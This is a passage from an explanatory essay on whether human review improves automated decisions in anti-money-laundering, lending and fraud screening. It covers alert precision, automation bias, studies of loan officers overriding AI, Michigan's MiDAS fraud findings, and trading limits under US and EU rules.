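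Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that practice does not eliminate it. They also examined automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine or fail to act because it gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias.

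Advice from language models can have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive correct advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors scored about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice, although all had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the lack of correct advice on those three cases rather than from doctors following the errors.

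Investigators who review money-laundering alerts can easily become complacent. They work under time pressure, and software that recommends closing an alert will usually be right because most alerts are false. An investigator who always accepts that recommendation could work for weeks without seeing a mistake.

### How many laundering alerts are false

A widely repeated claim is that about 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. This means a precision of about 5%, not a false-alarm rate of 95%. Tariq and Hassani give the figure as an average "according to some statistics", and their reference leads to a list of statistics on the blog of Persona, a company that sells identity-verification software. This is weak evidence for a worldwide average.

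*Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby group, gives firmer figures. It reported that 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. That is consistent with the 95% figure but doesn't confirm it, because one report can cover several alerts, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report was probably above 4%. The group also campaigns for changes to the reporting rules and has an interest in showing that they waste effort.

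Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation. Among the American banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, the median share of reports that prompted one was 4%.

Combining the American ratio of reports to alerts with the European rate of use gives a very rough estimate of one investigation for every 250 alerts. The other 249 were not necessarily false, because an investigator may close an alert on real laundering, or the police may lack the staff to follow up a good report. Security analysts also distinguish alerts about something that did not happen from correct alerts about something the organisation has decided to tolerate. This distinction would help banks too, since a rule that flags large cash deposits is working as designed when it flags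 a supermarket.

Whichever definition a bank uses, at most a few percent of its alerts are real cases. People can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

### When removing alerts catches more

If a bank sends its reviewers fewer alerts, some of those it drops will be real. That loss can still be worth accepting, because

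bad cases caught = bad cases in the queue × share of those that reviewers catch

Suppose a filter keeps a share k of the bad cases, and the shorter queue raises the share that reviewers catch from h₁ to h₂. The bank catches more bad cases overall if

k > h₁ ÷ h₂

If reviewers improve from catching 70% of the bad cases they see to catching 80%, the filter can discard up to 12.5% of bad cases without the bank catching fewer overall. Security filters in live use typically aim to discard fewer than 2% of real threats, according to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. To make up for a 2% loss, reviewers would only have to improve from 70% to a little over 71%.

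The gain is larger when reviewers cannot reach the whole queue. Suppose the bank's staff can examine only 1,000 of the 5,090 daily alerts and take them in no particular order. They will examine about 18 of the 90 bad cases. If a filter removes 4,000 alerts, including nine bad ones, they will examine about 74 bad cases, even if they are no more attentive.

In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of removing alerts. They had 124 students, most of them in pairs, play security analysts for 50 minutes. The students used a university's real monitoring system, into which the researchers had injected two simulated attacks. About half of the 63 groups saw alerts from the default set of 19,731 rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules (14%), most of which covered activities the university allows, such as using chat software. Neither attack triggered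 any of those rules, so switching them off removed no alerts about the attacks.

The groups with fewer rules had about three times the odds of reporting the quieter attack, which raised a single high-priority alert. There was no clear difference for the louder attack, which raised many. Overall, 71% of the groups with fewer rules reported at least one attack, compared with 57% of the others. This is direct evidence that irrelevant alerts can hide a real one. However, the participants were students who knew that at least one attack was coming, and the researchers knew in advance which rules were irrelevant, whereas a bank has to work that out from past cases.

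TD Bank's American business cut alerts by leaving payments unmonitored. Better reviewing could not make up for this, because those payments produced no alerts to review. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. This included most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the main American network for batch payments. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. In October 2024, it pleaded guilty to violating anti-money-laundering law and conspiring to launder money.

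A filter that was sensible when it was written can later hide suspicious activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that in repositories of security detection rules, exclusions written to silence false alarms accumulate and persist. In finance, an exclusion for a supermarket's cash deposits should expire when the supermarket is sold, but someone has to remember that the exclusion exists. Giving each exclusion an end date and sampling the alerts it suppresses would limit the damage.

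### Ranking and grouping

An operator can also keep every alert, rank them, and cap the queue at the number that reviewers have time for. Security teams do a version of this called risk-based alerting, which scores each alert partly by what else has happened around it. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signals of risk:

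- the severity level of the rule that raised the alert
- many alerts on the same machine within a short time
- many different kinds of alert on the same machine
- a kind of alert that rarely occurs
- irregular timing, since harmless automatic tasks often run on a schedule

They combined the signals in a weighted average and tested it on eight sets of alerts, using the other seven sets to choose the weights for each one. A true alert ranked above a false one about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for chance. Variety was the best single signal. Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance on their own.

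The set with the lowest share of true alerts had 44 among 9,186. The top 10% of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with an average of 28.6 in the top 10% by severity. A team that can review only a tenth of its alerts would therefore see about 14 more true alerts for the same work. True alerts are also less rare in the top tenth of the combined ranking, at 4.7% compared with 0.5% in the whole set. If analysts reviewed every alert and missed 30% of the true ones, they would catch 30.8. They would catch as many by reviewing only the top tenth if their miss rate fell to 28.4%.

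Uetz and colleagues did not test the ranking with analysts, so it is unknown whether the miss rate would fall. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company's network, and the attack in it was simulated. An attacker who knows about the scoring could also keep the scores low by spreading an attack over a longer time.

Counting different kinds of alert would make sense for laundering too. A customer who triggers separate rules for cash deposits, new foreign payees and money that leaves within hours looks more suspicious than one who triggers the cash rule three times. The best-performing version uses alerts from before and after the one it is scoring, which delays the score by about half an hour. That would be too slow to stop an instant payment, but Tariq and Hassani point out that banks hardly need real-time detection for laundering, since reporting deadlines can be as long as 60 days.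 Launderers may work over weeks, so a bank would need longer time windows than the hour or so that worked best against intruders.

Ranking by money at risk means multiplying the chance that an alert is real by the amount involved. An alert with a 2% chance of being real and $50,000 involved then ranks above one with a 20% chance and $500. This works better for fraud, where the amount is close to what the bank or its customer would lose, than for laundering. Launderers split large sums into small payments, so the bank should at least use the customer's total. The nearest equivalent in computer security is to give extra weight to important machines and users, which Uetz and colleagues deliberately left out because they considered such weights subjective.

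Grouping alerts by customer can make a review worthwhile, as in the earlier example of a shop that suddenly paid six strangers. Grouping alerts can also save a great deal of work. Ndichu and colleagues describe a security system called DeepCASE, which clusters alerts that follow similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole cluster at once. It cut analysts' workload by about 90% in an evaluation on real company data and synthetic data. Because a wrong label applies to every alert in the cluster, a bank should check a few cases from each. Only a small minority of the 87 core studies in the survey had evidence from working security teams.

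### Planted test cases

Airport security software sometimes inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Airports use this to train screeners and monitor each one's performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. For about half of the students, the added displays all contained a T and were scattered through the task, while for the others they came as a block in the middle and half contained a T. In a later experiment with 32 students and two kinds of target, the share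 of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

In another experiment, however, planting only one kind of target did not help the 160 students find the other kind. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planting only cases of cash split into small deposits should therefore not help a bank's reviewers spot shell companies.

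The wider evidence on how to reduce misses of rare targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and those also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

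Planted cases measure reviewers' attention even if they do not improve it. A bank that doesn't know its reviewers' miss rate cannot work out which payments to send them. Rosso and colleagues built their software to make this kind of measurement. It assembles realistic attacks, injects them into the data that a team monitors, and compares the team's reports with the known answers. A bank could do the same with invented customers, as long as it removes them before anyone files a report with the authorities. The bank would also learn whether the monitor had raised an alert.

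### Software that gathers the evidence

Investigators spend much of their time collecting account histories, customer details and earlier cases. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that uses a language model for part of this work. For each alert, software retrieves relevant documents. The model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite a document for each claim. A checker rejects invented citations and figures that do not match the documents. Finally, the system changes or removes a key piece of evidence to test whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly.

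Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on 20,000 synthetic alerts modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. The last column of the table follows from their precision and recall figures:

| Method | Precision | Recall | False escalations per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | 355 |
| Decision trees | 42% | 66% | 91 |
| Graph model | 46% | 71% | 83 |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 134 |
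| Language model with retrieved documents | 49% | 73% | 76 |
| Full system | 53% | 75% | 67 |

The full system misses three more real cases in every 100 than the rules do, but it sends reviewers 288 fewer false ones. By the formula above, the bank catches more real cases overall if the shorter queue makes reviewers at least 4% better at recognising them, for instance by raising their hit rate from 70% to 73%. The graph model already cuts false escalations to 83, so most of the reduction doesn't need a language model. The language model alone did worse than both conventional models.

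The stronger reason to use the system is the written evidence it gives the reviewer. In the full system, 98% of the model's citations pointed to documents that existed, compared with 62% without retrieval. But the cited document did not support about 12% of the sentences in the full system's explanations.

No human reviewers took part in the test, so it is unknown whether they would notice those sentences. A well-organised summary could free an investigator to think about the case, or it could lead her to stop checking, as the research on complacency suggests. A bank could find out by planting test cases with known errors in their summaries and counting how many of the errors its reviewers catch.

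## Whether human review improves decisions

A reviewer improves on a machine's decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a lender's model decides 90 of 100 loan applications correctly. If an officer reverses 4 of its 10 mistakes and 3 of its correct decisions, 91 decisions are correct. If she reverses the same 4 mistakes but 6 correct decisions, the total falls to 88.

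Many studies instead test whether people decide better with a machine than without one. The officer who ends up with 88 might have managed only 80 on her own, so the model has helped her even though she has made its decisions worse. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial in which a random group of bank loan officers gets an AI assistant and the others do not. A trial like this can measure whether the assistant helps the officers, but to learn whether the officers improve on the AI, the bank also needs to know how well the AI would have decided alone.

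### Loan officers with the final say

At a lending company in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided applications until 2020, and an AI system then decided them alone until mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has made the final decision. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited the rates the AI could set for risky borrowers. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, including ones that are hard to judge from data.

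Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI uses over 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can then change any of the terms but has to record her reasons.

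| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term of the credit line (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Estimated profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The officers lent more money, charged less for it and gave borrowers longer to repay, and the estimated profit was about 1,000 yuan higher per loan. With every loan weighted equally, they added value averaging 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

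The average gain is uncertain because nobody can observe how borrowers would have behaved on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's smaller, more expensive loan. Where the AI would have refused a loan, they assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the recent average rate. They also leave the officers' pay out of their profit formula. The gain is only 0.2%, so modest changes to these assumptions could turn it into a loss.

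Loan officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why there had been a lawsuit. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working during the busiest hours. Each factor was associated with a change of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in the gain, which is at least as large as the average gain.

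*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

Escalation rules that send the hardest cases to people may not always improve decisions, because cases can be hard for different reasons. A case can be hard because there are many figures to weigh, which a machine may do better, or because the file lacks an important fact, which an officer may be able to find out by asking. A low confidence score does not distinguish between these reasons.

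*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the best result for human review. In its field experiment, people working with an algorithm made better loan decisions than either people or the algorithm alone. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Together, the people and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

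The evaluators were most successful when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons did not fit together. For example, an algorithm might reject an applicant while listing her long record of punctual repayment as a main factor. Showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements with the algorithm more accurate, but not much more frequent. Evaluators made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm too often.

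### An experiment with discretion

In the studies at the Chinese lender and elsewhere, officers could already overrule the machine. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested the effect of giving people more power to do so. It studied companies that act as lenders by letting business customers pay later. These companies used an online platform that generated a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. A random half of the companies also got a slider for adjusting the recommendation.

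The companies with the slider saw a larger fall in the credit risk of their customers as a whole and a larger rise in future sales orders. An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), reports that among the 428 companies, those with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total. Credit risk fell only among private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. It rose among customers that several suppliers were competing for, perhaps because the companies knowingly took more risk to win sales.

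This experiment is good evidence that people can contribute information that a model lacks. But people made the lending decisions in both groups, and many already departed from the recommendations before the experiment, so it compares more discretion with less. It also lasted only a few months, ending in February 2019, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Even that model seemed to do as well as people on private firms with social media accounts. Current models can use more kinds of data, so there are probably fewer borrowers about whom only a person knows something useful.

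A person can also affect what happens after the decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI advised on each investment, and bankers could change its advice. Their changes significantly altered the kind of advice given but left its average quality about the same.

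Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it just as closely when the bank presented it as purely human advice. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them think it was better. Presumably, a banker's involvement would also have made them more comfortable with bad advice.

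### What to show the reviewer

In two older experiments, professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online retailer, all from the review band of the retailer's model.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three analysts judge whether orders were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that had most influenced the score. Adding the score cut the average decision time from 60 seconds to 45, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Random guessing would have been about as accurate, because the researchers had selected the orders so that half were fraudulent. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%.

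That result did not survive a more realistic test. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, went back to the same three analysts with more orders, of which 15% were fraudulent, the real rate for orders that the retailer sent to review. Analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work. The last column gives the range for three methods of generating explanations:

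| | Order details only | With fraud score | With score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9–83.2% |
| Share of fraud caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4–40.5% |
| Honest orders declined | 18.7% | 12.0% | 8.0–12.1% |
| Orders passed to a senior colleague | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Average time (seconds) | 79 | 51 | 58–67 |
| Possible revenue lost through mistakes | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.7–11.6% |

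The score mainly saved time. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each referral to a senior colleague, so the drop in referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Accuracy rose because analysts declined fewer honest orders, but they caught hardly any more fraud, and the small improvement in revenue could have been due to chance. The analysts completed the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

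Explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, even though the analysts felt more confident. Meaningless explanations, based on things like the last two digits of an internet address, worked about as well as real ones. A bank that chose its review software based on how helpful analysts found it could therefore choose badly.

Neither experiment included the model deciding alone, but the cost estimates that Amarasinghe and colleagues used allow a rough comparison. Per dollar of order value, an honest order that goes through is worth $4, including the customer's future business. Wrongly declining it costs $0.80, and letting a fraud through costs $3. If honest and fraudulent orders are the same size, the losses from treating all reviewed orders alike are:

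- approve everything: (0.15 × 3) ÷ (0.85 × 4) = 13% of possible revenue
- decline everything: (0.85 × 0.8) ÷ (0.85 × 4) = 20% of possible revenue

Before counting their pay, the analysts lost 8.9% with the score, less than either blanket rule would have lost. Approving everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were, but would have lost more. A model with a better cut-off might have matched the analysts, but nobody tested that.

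Reviewers sometimes make better decisions with less information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the AI's score as a percentage, while others saw only whether it was above or below a threshold. When the threshold was 50%, the threshold group was 4 percentage points more accurate than specialists who saw the percentage and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. It also took about 7% less time than the percentage group.

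Showing a loan specialist only whether the AI's estimate is above 50% could help if she gives the AI too little weight. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. She might refuse the loan if she saw that figure. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't distinguish the applicant from one with a 90% chance, so she is more likely to approve.

The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible use of the information, leaving about 6 points. In this experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best possible use was to follow the AI every time. Better presentation reduced the harm from involving the specialists, but a lender would still have done better using the AI alone.

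Incentives also affect what reviewers are willing to look at. In a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people were more likely to override an AI when an explanation showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

### Evidence from other fields

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

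People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). However, in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, found a g of −0.23 for the same comparison. The studies are too different to show that the shortfall has grown, but it has evidently persisted with more capable models.

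The comparison is demanding because an operator does not always know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better. Choosing the better performer after the results are in also overstates its performance when an experiment is small. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The 2024 analysis found that combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI alone, and worsened them when the AI alone did better. A bank could apply this by having its reviewers and its model decide the same cases separately before choosing who gets the final say. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI divided a task between them. That finding comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain it.

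Some reviewers can do better than an algorithm even if the average reviewer does not. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Information the algorithm lacked helped predict these judges' decisions but not those of the weaker judges. The better judges may have been better at picking out which information mattered, although the sample was small.

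*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines what people do when a score is wrong. Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some scores incorrectly. When a displayed score was too low, the workers were more likely to send the case for investigation than that score alone would suggest. Social workers who then visited the families often agreed that the families needed help, and accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher.

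The hotline workers could compare the score with the caller's account, which may be how they noticed that something was wrong. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigated reports that led to services or concerned a family with an open case rose from 37% to 44%. Other changes in the county could have contributed to that rise.

The workers also changed who was affected by mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an analysis of the same hotline that compared the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation. The gap was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% with the workers' decisions. A smaller gap does not by itself mean that the decisions were more accurate, but a bank that measured only losses would miss this kind of effect.

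### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system compared claims with other records, including the wages that employers reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire if they did not match. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The penalty could be four times the amount supposedly overpaid, on top of repayment.

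Some errors came from averaging wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 every week, and the system would treat her truthful claim for the last seven weeks as false.

The system also had a fault in importing data. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press indicated that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

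In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and it later reviewed the old findings. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), a union newspaper report from Michigan Building Trades, gives the figures for cases the computer had decided alone. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the agency's own figures for cases with some staff involvement, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the final total.

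| Type of case | Cases reviewed | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Flagged by computer, then handled partly by staff (results to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final total announced in August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

The gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure how much the staff helped, because these cases had also involved contact with the claimant, according to the agency's announcement of the second review, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants who answered the agency may have had different cases from those who never did. What claimants told the agency may also have helped more than the staff's judgement.

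Even with staff involved, the agency overturned nearly half of the findings. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had relied on averaged quarterly wages. An employee who saw only the averaged figure could not catch this by checking the file more carefully. Bookkeepers may face a similar problem. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes early evidence that AI errors may be getting through accounting systems even when people review the entries.

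In February 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reached an agreement with the plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agreement formalized the practices the agency had adopted after it stopped automatic decisions. Later that year, the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. In 2022, the state's highest court ruled that people wrongly accused of fraud could also seek money from the state, ClickOnDetroit reported, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement.

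Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015 to 2019) used similar arithmetic. It divided people's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming welfare. Officials used to ask employers for payslips before demanding repayment, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

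### What a reviewer needs

The evidence that human review improves decisions is strongest when reviewers have useful information that the model lacks. In the slider experiment, discretion reduced credit risk only for the firms about which the model had the least information. The Chinese loans show the same pattern, though not in an experiment. A bank can test whether its own reviewers have such information by comparing payments with the same model score. If they do, the payments they consider suspicious should turn out to be bad more often than the others. The bank should record their opinions on a random sample of payments and let all of those through, as Stripe did to test its model.

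Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the machine, because knowing that a score is wrong doesn't help if they have to follow it. The slider experiment is again the best evidence, and workers at the Allegheny hotline used that authority well in practice. Authority can also do harm, as it did for 43% of the Chinese loans. That lender requires a written reason for each override, which at least lets a manager see later which kinds of reasons led to better decisions.

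The evidence that reviewers do better with more time is weaker. The Chinese officers added less value during busy hours and around holidays, but other things may also differ at those times. None of these lending or fraud experiments gave some reviewers more time than others. Still, an officer probably couldn't learn about a borrower's family or a lawsuit without something like the 30-minute meeting. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each case usually has to rely on the data the model has already used.

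Feedback on outcomes should help reviewers learn which of their overrides were right. The closest evidence from lending comes from the Chinese lender, which in July 2024 began to count the quality of approved loans, including defaults, in its officers' evaluations. Afterwards, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm. But tiredness and distrust of the AI did more harm, perhaps because officers became more anxious about approving a bad loan. The new evaluations changed incentives as well as feedback, and the study compares only the periods before and after the change.

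The evidence for offering an appeal comes from Michigan's MiDAS and from Robodebt, where the people affected had facts that the agency lacked. But offering an appeal is not enough. None of the people in the 62,000 cases in Michigan's final review had appealed, and the agency overturned about 44,000 of those cases. An agency therefore cannot assume that its decisions are right because it receives few appeals. It also needs to check a random sample of the cases in which nobody complained, and to contact the people concerned.

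## Hard limits, delays and automatic stops

High-speed trading and instant payments happen too fast for human review, so their operators need checks that act automatically. These checks can reject a single order or payment, cap a running total, pause an activity or shut it down. People still set the limits beforehand and decide when to lift a stop, and they can get either decision wrong.

### Limits on single orders

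A price collar rejects an order that is too far from a reference price. If a share last traded at $50 and the collar is 5%, the trading firm's software rejects any buy order priced above $52.50. Size limits reject orders for too many shares or too much money. The software applies these limits before the order reaches the exchange, so no trade has to be reversed.

A firm can easily make the mistake of checking an order's size only after an algorithm has split it. Suppose a trader wants 10,000 shares but types 10 million, and an algorithm splits the order into 20,000 orders of 500 shares. Each passes a limit of 5,000 shares. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, tells firms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to check the original order as well as the small ones. It also tells them to check the running total, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop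 and keeps buying.

According to ESMA, even the trading desk must not be able to override a hard block, and traders must not be able to get around one by splitting an order. Changing the limit requires a thorough review involving risk and compliance staff. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the trader do something before the order goes through, such as retyping its details.

Hard limits fail mostly because firms set or maintain them badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that set thresholds unsuited to their business, left certain types of order out of their controls, and used outside vendors' tools they did not understand. Some firms also had no adequate procedure for temporary increases. If a broker raises a customer's limit from $50 million to $80 million for one day and nobody lowers it again, a mistaken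 order for $75 million a month later will get through. The list gives no counts, so it does not show how often limits fail in these ways. Missing or badly set limits contributed to the losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022.

### Limits on running totals

A capital threshold limits the total that a customer or firm can have at risk. Suppose a broker sets a customer's threshold at $20 million. The customer has bought $12 million of shares and has another $5 million of orders waiting, so the broker's software rejects a new order for $4 million. Software that counted only completed trades would have accepted it, and the customer could have ended up $1 million over the threshold.

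A broker needs a threshold for its own total exposure as well as one for each customer, because ten customers with thresholds of $20 million each could together expose it to $200 million. FINRA found that some firms relied on several separate control systems without considering the total across them.

A spending cap does the same job for payments, usually over a set period. With a cap of $5 million per clock hour, a faulty process can pay out $5 million just before two o'clock and another $5 million just after. Applying the cap to any 60 consecutive minutes would prevent this.

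A cap on total payments also holds up good payments along with faulty ones. Once the process reaches $5 million, all further payments wait until someone raises the cap or the period ends. To avoid this on ordinary days, the operator has to set the cap above the total for the busiest normal hour, which makes the possible loss at least that large. Separate caps for different kinds of payment allow tighter limits. If a company rarely sends more than $50,000 an hour to new suppliers, it can cap those payments at $100,000 an hour without changing the limits on other payments.

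Under European law, a bank that offers instant euro payments must let customers set a maximum amount per payment or per day, and must not carry out an instant payment above it. Customers can change the maximum at any time before making a payment. This protects a customer if a thief gets hold of their phone but not their password. However, a fraudster who persuades a customer to send money can also persuade them to raise the limit.

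### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3-5*, 2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to control the risks of that access. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure. Brokers must keep the financial limits under their own direct and exclusive control, even when the orders come from a customer.

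Rule 15c3-5 was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 17*, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. In June 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed abolishing another trading rule, Rule 611, and making matching amendments to Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the amendments should not change its limits.

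The European counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6. Britain has kept its own copy since leaving the EU.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers that have access to an exchange or similar trading system, or give it to others | Firms that trade by algorithm, and firms that give clients direct access to exchanges |
| Single orders | Reject orders outside price or size limits, and apparent duplicates | Reject orders outside price, value or volume limits |
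| Running totals | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits, based partly on the firm's capital |
| Runaway programs | Apply price and size limits to single orders or over a short period | Limit the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Emergency stop | No explicit requirement | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
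| Monitoring | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Yearly checks | Review the controls; the chief executive certifies them | Assess the systems; test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

RTS 6 also allows a firm to release an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade alone. The risk managers must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it.

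The European rule is more specific, but neither rule gives a figure for any limit. A firm can therefore install every control in the table but set the limits too high to matter. According to the law firm CMS, the FCA reviewed a sample of British trading firms and found wide differences in how well they complied with RTS 6. In a non-binding briefing, ESMA asks firms to base their limits on quantitative data, count how often each one is triggered, and consider the effect of trading signals that come from AI models.

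### Kill switches

A kill switch halts a whole system or trading strategy at once. A person usually has to decide to use it, so it is slower than a limit.

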